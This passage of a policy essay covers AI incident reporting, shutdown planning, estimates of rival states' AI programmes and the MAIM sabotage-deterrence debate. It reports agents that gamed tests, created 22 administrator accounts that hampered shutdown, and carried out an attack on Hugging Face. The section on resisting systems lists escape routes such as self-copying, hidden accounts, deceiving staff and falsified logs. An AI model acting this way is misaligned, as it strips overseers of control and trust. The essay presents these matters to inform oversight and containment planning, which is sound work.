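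The US nuclear regulator already has similar powers. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, including many that cause no harm. In 2024, a Connecticut plant reported that a backup barrier against radiation had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered OpenAI's alert of 27 June. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Other reforms took longer. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire rules only in 1980, and AI models change far more in five years than reactors do.

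In US aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another writes the rules. Ortega would give both jobs to a single agency. That might speed up reform, but investigators could be reluctant to conclude that their own agency's rules had contributed to an accident.

Ortega's regime would not have covered the four 2026 incidents, because it applies only to publicly released models and all four happened during testing. Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal use. Even then, the 24-hour period would start only when the company discovered the incident. In the Medicare incident, the rule would have cut the total delay from 83 days to about 55. A duty to check agents' internet activity within, say, a week would have saved much more time, but Ortega leaves open how actively developers should search for incidents.

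Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require reports of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, including during development. In the United States, a federal task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026).

### Over-reporting, blame and secrecy

A duty to report near misses could swamp an agency with trivial reports. Ortega replies that most events wouldn't weaken any claim in a national security case. But the proposal doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, so a cautious company lawyer might report everything. Setting deadlines by severity, as nuclear regulation does, would help, with an immediate telephone call for the worst events and a routine written report for the rest. An agency should keep the minor reports, since OpenAI's warning signs in May and June seemed minor when staff looked at each one separately.

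Companies may also search less carefully if they expect punishment for what they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review, and Australian ministers responded by asking whether the company had broken the law. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, and is considering a criminal offence for failing to prevent harm. Combining the two is sensible if the protection covers honest mistakes. If it also covered companies that had ignored repeated alerts, reporting would become an easy way to escape responsibility for negligence.

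Incident reports can also reveal software flaws and trade secrets. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish it after it is repaired. Trade secrets are harder to handle because the company has an interest in deciding what counts as one. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

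*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* included plenty that was embarrassing to OpenAI, so a commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong went too far in arguing that nobody should call such a report independent. A better criticism is that the investigators' remit left out the events of May and OpenAI's handling of its own investigation. US air-accident investigators, by contrast, have a legal right to maintenance records and interviews with staff. METR wants something closer to this for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data.

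### When the system may resist

In all four cases, people could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. An emergency plan for loss of control has to work even on a system that tries to keep running. Such a system might copy itself to other computers, create hidden accounts, or convince an employee that the alarm is false. It could do this without being hostile, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing almost any task.

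The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score, but they still made a shutdown harder by creating 22 administrator accounts that responders had to delete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, then found another version on 29 July. A lab that can overlook a model nobody is hiding would have much more trouble finding one that was hiding itself. The first requirement is therefore an up-to-date list of every running copy and who can stop each one.

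The means of stopping the system must also be beyond its reach. A shutdown command sent over the lab's network is useless if the system controls the network, so staff need a way to disconnect the machines by hand, and phones that don't depend on the lab's computers to reach one another. A lab can also set the machines to stop unless a person regularly renews their permission to run. Trains use the same principle with a handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The key for renewing permission would have to stay on a separate device, or the system might steal it and renew its own permission.

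None of this can stop a copy that has already left the lab. Cloud companies would have to search their own machines, and governments might have to coordinate the search across borders, but they might still miss some copies. The SL5 draft's limits on outgoing data would slow a model's escape as well as a theft. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

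A shutdown is most likely to work early, when the evidence for it is weakest. Labs should therefore agree in advance which signs will trigger one, such as an agent gaining administrator access or altering its own logs. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the METR and Redwood investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, but a lab that waited for a clearer warning might face a system better able to resist shutdown.

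Leaders will also hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals or banks depend on. A plan can make the decision easier by starting with smaller steps, such as cutting the system's internet access and removing its permissions, and by keeping an older, well-understood model ready to take over essential work. Responders need to confirm that the shutdown worked by using equipment the system never controlled to check power use and network traffic, because the system's own logs might falsely show that it had stopped.

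## Estimating what a rival state has and intends

A government worried about a foreign AI programme has to work from incomplete evidence, because it can't search that country's logs the way a lab can search its own after an incident. AI makes this evidence easier to misread. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

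### How analysts build an estimate

Analysts try to keep a rival's capability separate from its intentions. In 1957, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. According to Minval Politika's summary of a Foreign Policy article, the forecast rested on what Soviet factories could produce. In 1960, the Soviet Union had only a handful.

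Intentions are harder to observe than capabilities, so analysts look for indicators, which are events that would be more likely if the rival had a particular plan. An indicator is of little use if it would be equally likely under an innocent explanation. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, taught analysts to list competing hypotheses and look for evidence against each, because people tend to collect support for what they already believe.

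Suppose analysts discover a large new data centre in a rival country and consider three explanations. The observations are invented.

| Observation | Commercial service | State plan to spread AI through industry | Secret bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order of AI chips | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| New power station next door | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| No outside customers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
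| Leading researchers stop publishing | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |

The missing customers and silent researchers help the analysts choose between the explanations, whereas the chips and the power station look alarming but fit each explanation equally well. The analysts might report that a secret bid has become more likely, but with low confidence if they learned about the customers from a single informant. They should also say what would change their minds, such as finding that a bank runs its software at the site.

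### What analysts can see

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that large data centres need conspicuous construction and a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore make informed estimates of a rival's computing power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) adds other things that can be counted, namely chip factories, the machines that print circuits onto chips, and elite engineers, who he says number in the hundreds.

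It is much harder to find out who is using the chips and for what. A country can run a data centre on foreign soil, and in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls. Brundage doubts that observers can tell military from civilian computing by outside signs alone. Satellite photographs don't show when a better training algorithm gets more out of the same chips, and a lab can use its best model internally for months before outsiders hear of it.

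Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. He points out that chips, power and skilled staff all have ordinary civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove that a secret programme exists (Il Quotidiano del Sud, *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?*, 2026).

Even accurate counts of a rival's resources can mislead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes how Americans mistake Chinese resources for useful capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips. Stories about star researchers returning to China are also unrepresentative. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in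 2025.

Benchmark scores give another rough measure. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* put the American lead at two to three months in April 2026, but such comparisons leave out unreleased models. Panelists whose discussion is described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) thought benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk, and would rather know whether a system can automate research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

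Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), specialists connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States can no longer judge what rivals might invent by looking at its own research. It could do so for decades because everyone depended on scarce experts. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea in codebreaking, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. A rival needs only one to succeed, and would keep it secret. They therefore want the United States to run such searches itself, at scale, to learn what is possible.

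### How much an alarm should change an estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a secret bid for AI dominance. They watch for its leading researchers to stop publishing, which they expect in 80% of real bids but also in 10% of innocent cases, for instance because companies have become more protective of trade secrets. The researchers then stop publishing.

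It is tempting to conclude that a bid is 80% likely. But imagine 1,000 such situations. Fifty contain a real bid, and the indicator fires in 40 of them. The other 950 are innocent, and it fires in 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30%:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

After the alarm, a secret bid is six times as likely as before, but an innocent explanation is still more than twice as likely as a bid. This result depends heavily on the prior, the probability the analysts gave to a bid before the alarm.

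| Chance before any alarm | Chance after an alarm | Chance if no alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Two analysts who began with priors of 1% and 20% could both do the arithmetic correctly and still reach very different conclusions about what the silence meant. Nobody can calculate the right prior from past cases, because there are none. Analysts should therefore show policymakers the range of estimates and explain which assumptions produce each end.

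Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching every real case. If the indicator never missed a bid, an alarm would still imply only a 34% chance of one. If it still missed one bid in five but fired in just 2% of innocent cases, that chance would be 68%. A second alarm from an independent indicator with the original error rates would raise the chance from 30% to 77%. If both indicators relied on the same informant, the second would add little.

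The rival may also learn what the analysts are watching and tell its researchers to keep publishing minor papers. If the indicator then fired in only 20% of real bids, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of a bid from 5% to about 10%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 4.5%.

Analysts have few established tools for estimating a rival state's AI capabilities and intentions. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, built a prototype warning board for Chinese AI from data on people, institutions and research. Its paper *China's Cognitive AI Research* judged that the United States and its allies still couldn't gather enough detail to support rational decisions. This kind of monitoring also depends on open scientific literature, which would stop being available in the case that matters most.

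Whether a 30% chance justifies drastic action is a separate question that depends partly on how much a rival could gain by succeeding.

### What a lead would be worth

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and asks how it would alter the balance between the United States and China. He proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
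- more influence over what people around the world read and hear
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- wider political effects of all this change.

The fourth could leave both the country that built the system and its rival worse off than before. For the others to work, a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then reorganise factories, armed forces or ministries around it. Stokes thinks this will sometimes be unworkable.

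He also divides the contest into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case neither government would know which phase it was in.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

An AI lead would give one nuclear power control over another only if AI could overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation, for example by finding hidden submarines or perfecting missile defence. Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough that has undermined American military superiority, but they worry that weapons programmes would be slow to respond to one. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late this century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Submarine builders couldn't keep up if AI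 produced a new way to find submarines every few years.

James Fearon, whose chapter also appears in the Perry World House volume, doubts that any attacker could be confident enough to strike. Thousands of steps would have to work at once, and nobody could rehearse them realistically. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would destroy all of them only about 13% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, at least one launcher would survive in about 18% of attempts, and one submarine can destroy many cities.

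The defender can also make the attacker's task harder without matching its AI, by deploying decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, or choosing routes at random. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a colleague of Fearon's suggests, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy vessels. A perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to smuggle bombs in. Russia already seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences.

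Fearon concludes that economic growth wouldn't translate into conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion unlikely. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

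Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence is not improbable just because it may be hard to imagine. That is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses the danger entirely, but Fearon's main argument is that an attacking government would still have to trust an untested plan with its own cities at stake, even if a superintelligence assured it that the plan would work.

His argument is weaker on timing. He expects countermeasures to succeed but admits that politics and organisation will affect how quickly they appear. A country can disperse bombers faster than it can replace a submarine fleet, so a defender that relied on one kind of weapon could face a dangerous gap. He also accepts that an early lead could help a country seize less vital territory or, in China's case, disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

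### When a lead becomes decisive

Putting these arguments together, a state would need to satisfy at least five conditions to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear rival:

1. Its lead lasts, despite the rival's own research, espionage and freely available models.
2. Its AI finds a reliable way to prevent nuclear retaliation.
3. It can manufacture and operate the new weapons at scale.
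4. The rival neither finds a countermeasure in time nor attacks while it still can.
5. Its leaders keep control of the AI and trust the weapons enough to rely on them.

If each condition had an independent 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about 8%. These figures are also invented, and independence is doubtful, since an AI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent could probably speed up manufacturing too. If meeting the first two conditions raised the chance of each of the others to 90%, the chance of all five would be about 26%.

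Analysts can use the list to decide where to look. A rival a few months ahead on benchmarks may have made progress on the first condition and none on the third. However, most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state could skip the hardest condition against them unless a nuclear ally came to their defence.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The argument that China is pursuing AGI relies largely on official documents. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal to a 2017 national plan that called for AI with strong powers of generalisation. Beijing's city government and national ministries backed a dedicated AGI institute in 2020, and in 2023 the city published measures to explore new paths to AGI. The latest national Five-Year Plan uses similar language. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and superintelligence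 the ultimate goal.

Company leaders have since become more explicit. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". According to Mint's *AI race*, Huawei's chairman said Chinese developers might need to speed up to reach the level where they could feel the risks Americans describe.

Others see China as trying to apply AI. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not seeking AGI. The national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, including 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, though it is unclear what the 70% measures. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

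The two sides even cite the same meeting, an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI led by Xi Jinping. The Jamestown Foundation stresses Xi's call to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, while AEI's *China's AI Strategy* stresses the state broadcaster's headline, which called for an "application-oriented approach".

A government might have held that meeting whether it wanted superintelligence or better factories. Much of the Jamestown Foundation's evidence is similarly ambiguous, since it counts plans for industrial models and AI agents as steps towards AGI. The adoption targets aren't decisive either, because a country can spread AI through its economy while a few labs pursue something more ambitious. China may also want to race but be held back by the shortage of advanced chips.

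Stokes's conclusion fits the evidence best. He describes Chinese policy as a messy mixture in which AGI is gaining importance but doesn't guide the whole field as it does in Silicon Valley. An analyst could reasonably say that China probably wants AGI but probably isn't making an all-out state bid for superintelligence, with moderate confidence about public policy and low confidence about secret programmes. The estimate should change if Beijing moves scarce chips from companies that serve customers to a single closed project.

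A state's fear of AI does not show that it will restrain its own development of the technology. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported in September that Beijing regarded AI as the main battleground of its rivalry with the United States and intended to keep developing it.

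### How a worst-case estimate can come true

Intelligence agencies have reason to describe the worst case, because governments punish them more for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes. *PLA Daily translation* (2026), a commentary on Chinese military writing about AGI, points out that overestimating China's ambitions risks needless escalation, while underestimating them risks surprise.

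An estimate of a rival can also be self-fulfilling, much as Leicht warned that forecasts of securitisation could be. In the earlier example of 1,000 situations, 95 innocent rivals set off the alarm. If the government answered every alarm with a secret crash programme, and a quarter of those innocent rivals responded by starting their own, there would be about 24 new bids. The share of situations involving a real bid would rise from 5% to about 7.4%. Analysts would then find evidence of a bid and might think they had been right all along.

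This is why Rendall and colleagues advise the United States not to provoke China into racing. Chinese officials make worst-case estimates too. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that the state security minister expects countries ahead in AI to cite national security while imposing technology controls and monopolising standards. To him, American chip restrictions appear to confirm this, whatever their purpose.

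Some people also profit from alarm about a rival. In 2021, a US commission cited China's progress while calling for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as full of industry insiders. A careful analyst would look for evidence from people who didn't stand to gain, though the insiders' interest doesn't make the warning false.

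Much of the American case against slowing down rests on the belief that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says that many people in the industry have defended this position to him after admitting they weren't China experts. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slower pace, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed threshold, people can use any estimate of the lead to argue for going faster, since a small lead seems precarious and even a large one could be extended. A government could avoid this by deciding in advance how many months of lead it needs and for what, such as testing a model or repairing hospital software, and then asking its analysts whether it has them.

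## Whether the threat of sabotage can deter a rival's AI project

A government that fears a rival is close to a decisive lead can try to catch up, negotiate or wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes another option, threatening to disable the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. The name echoes mutually assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently.

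### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that is behind in AI has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project while it can, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They think sabotage would probably work, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to defend. A government that expects its project to be stopped should then decide not to try to build superintelligence.

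In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI superpowers already deter one another by the threat of sabotage, without having agreed to do so. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would notice it and try to stop it. They also reject a moratorium, because they doubt that anyone could verify it, and they think it reckless to leave developers alone. Their own strategy combines deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing with China in ordinary economic and military uses.

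The escalation ladder has five kinds of action:

1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centres
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

Starting with milder actions gives the rival a chance to back down. Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* puts American options against a China that leads in AI in a similar order. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and considers bombing the most dangerous option.

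Although MAIM is supposed to arise by itself, Hendrycks and colleagues say that states need to maintain it. In their view, states should tell each other which projects would make them escalate. They should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and be transparent enough for rivals to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a consumer chatbot. A security engineer would normally advise hardening a project against sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should refrain from doing so, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that rivals cannot stop.

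### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side refrains from launching because it expects the other to see the missiles coming, identify the sender and fire back. A state following Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acts before any attack, disabling a dangerous AI project once it detects the project and judges that it might succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare sabotaging a rival's AI project with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but strategists usually keep that word for hitting an enemy who is about to strike. Disabling a project that might succeed next year is a preventive attack. The comparison also leaves out the risk of nuclear retaliation, which is the hardest part of the problem. The United States could attack Iran without that risk, but it has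 no such assurance with China.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD stable and check whether MAIM has each one.

| MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear trigger | AI advances in small steps |
| Both sides can see an attack coming | A project may be hidden or hard to assess |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI-assisted attack may be hard to trace |
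| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | A state may lose its ability to respond |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail |
| Warheads don't launch themselves | AI may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the rules | Governments haven't adopted any rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because a state that disables a project before it succeeds doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They are right that MAIM doesn't need guaranteed retaliation, but clear triggers and good visibility matter more under MAIM than under MAD because a government has to attack based on a forecast. Attribution also matters after the sabotage, when an angry victim might blame the wrong country.

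*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that waiting is dangerous, an assumption that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss the attacker incurs either way. With invented figures of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 1,020, and at a 1% chance that threshold rises to 100,000. Reliable retaliation therefore makes it safe for both sides to wait.

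The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate the loser completely, leaving it no comparable way to strike back. Fearon contradicts this by arguing that nuclear forces would survive a superintelligence. If he is right, the trailing state can wait and has much less reason to sabotage its rival.

### When a state would attack

A simple model shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. Let p be the chance that the rival's project is a real bid for dominance and would succeed if nobody interfered. Let s be the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the loss if the bid succeeds, and C the loss from attacking, including losses from the rival's likely response.

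If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it attacks, it pays C and still suffers L whenever the bid is real and the sabotage fails, so its expected loss is C + p × (1 − s) × L. Attacking is the better choice when

p × s × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20. The government should attack if p is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 40%. In the earlier warning example, the same alarm raised one analyst's estimate from 5% to 30% and another's from 10% to 47%, so only the second analyst would recommend an attack.

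The threshold is very sensitive to the other figures.

| Assumption | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 40% |
| Sabotage works a quarter of the time (s = 0.25) | 80% |
| The rival's response doubles the cost (C = 40) | 80% |
| Sabotage works a fifth of the time or less (s ≤ 0.2) | Never worth attacking |
| Losing is ten times as bad (L = 1,000) | 4% |

A government that used the last row would attack on a 5% suspicion, before any alarm.

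Even perfectly calibrated estimates lead to mistakes. Suppose analysts correctly put the chance of a bid at 45% in each of 100 cases. If the government attacks every time, 55 of its targets will be innocent, and because sabotage works only half the time, it will stop about 22 of the 45 real bids. If the analysts correctly put the chance at 35% in another 100 cases and the government holds back, 35 real bids will go ahead.

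Errors in the estimates make this worse. If the evidence supports 30% but the analysts' estimate is 15 points too high, the government launches an unjustified attack. If the evidence supports 50% and the estimate is 15 points too low, the government fails to act when it should. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed bids, and lowering it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both, though automated surveillance won't necessarily provide it. One military system mistook a Chinese container ship for a secret carrier of nuclear materials, according to The Standard's *Beyond the shadow war*.

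### Seeing a bid in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could get good enough evidence about the other's AI project. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms. AI development is also spread over many labs and sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it.

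Arnold adds that spying can itself increase tension, because an agent who monitors a lab's progress can also steal its methods. Each side may then fear that the other is about to attack, and so attack first. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr similarly warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a warning Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

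Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Frightened states would spy on one another and might attack by mistake even if nobody had proposed MAIM. An agreed escalation ladder and some transparency would at least make mistakes less likely.

This reply is only partly convincing. The uncertainty does exist without MAIM, and inspections would improve everyone's estimate of p. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change until governments can easily justify sabotage at home and abroad, which lowers C in the model. If C fell from 20 to 10, the threshold would fall from 40% to 20%, and governments would attack more innocent projects. MAIM is therefore safer if transparency comes before sabotage becomes acceptable than if it comes afterwards.

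Hendrycks and colleagues say that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and without inspections it may not see enough. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move to inspections later. That could happen, but deterrence would then be least reliable at the start.

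### Where the red line would be

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. He expects the recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

MIRI's Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. Once AI systems can do research by themselves, a country might be very close to a decisive advantage, and some researchers expect the last stage to go too quickly for anyone to react. A lab could also approach the line gradually, by handing slightly more of its research to AI systems each month. A model built to write ordinary software might turn out to be good at AI research too, perhaps only after its developers had finished training it and given it better tools.

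Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if states did misunderstand each other about AI, a small act of sabotage would show that one of them had gone too far.

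Vague threats can work, but the power grid is an easy case because everyone notices a blackout. A recursion might run for weeks without any outsider knowing. A small act of sabotage is a clear warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and can tell which project provoked it. The covert methods low on the escalation ladder are the least suited to giving such a warning.

Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Governments can see these more easily, but drawing the line there would mean giving up or delaying many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary if recursion is too close to superintelligence. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments currently regard training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as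 unthinkable. It would therefore be harder to justify attacking someone for crossing an earlier line.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an attempt would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the opponent worse off even if the attempt succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, which is usually less provocative than punishment but has to be reliable.

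MIRI's Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay a rival's AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it might have reached. He reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects and carried on with their own more slowly. The RAND critics add that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

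Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is unusually exposed because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and because developers would fall behind if they stopped to protect everything. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles recently hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. This is some evidence that such buildings are vulnerable, but damaging data centres in wartime is much easier than stopping a well-funded national project for good.

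A delay might still be worth causing, because six months could give the weaker state time to catch up or both sides time to negotiate. But if each side delays the other by six months, neither has gained on the other.

Delay may also fail to deter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values winning at 100 and expects to lose 10 if its attempt fails. If sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or 45, so the government goes ahead. Even if that chance is 90%, the attempt is still worth 1. To deter the government with a 50% chance of stopping it, the other side would have to raise the loss from failure above 100, which means imposing a punishment beyond the loss of the project.

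Fear of losing control can change the result. Suppose the same government believes that a completed superintelligence has a 30% chance of escaping control, with a loss of 200 if it does. Completing the project is then worth only 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or 10, and a 50% chance of sabotage reduces the value of the attempt to zero. Convincing leaders that they might lose control could therefore deter them as much as the sabotage does. Abecassis also acknowledges that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that looks good on average.

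The RAND critics object that a state gains little by giving in to the threat. If it stops, it loses its programme, which is about the worst that sabotage would do to it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would help even against a state that refused to stop, because that state would have to spend money on defences, would have reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These effects would be useful, but they would slow a race and make it less reckless rather than prevent it.

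### Who would deter whom

A country bidding for dominance through AI can issue threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American lab would have to take that risk seriously, and might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

This is much the same threat that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague red lines can deter. If it protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres, so the United States could race without much fear of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the cases differ because a government facing total domination will take risks that it wouldn't take just to black out a city. Their argument depends on whether the government believes it faces domination.

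The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. The RAND critics call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that seeking total dominance is coercive and that other states could treat it as an act of war. They see sabotage as a form of self-defence. Each government would probably adopt whichever view suited it, and a country whose data centre had been attacked would be unlikely to accept that it had started the conflict.

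The RAND critics also point out that a state which reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack. A threat meant to slow the leading state might therefore make it hurry or hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that hidden and hurried projects are dangerous, and say this is why states need to discuss the escalation ladder before a crisis. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading state's models.

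Wildeford and Delaney suggest instead that nobody may have to attack, because nobody will have a large lead. China could steal the weights of American models, or the two countries could stay a few months apart. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on their article accepted that a small, stable gap gives little reason for sabotage, but worried that even a few months could become a large gap in capability once AI research accelerated. The reader also suggested counting theft as a kind of sabotage, since it too reduces the leader's advantage.

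### Does MAIM already restrain anyone?

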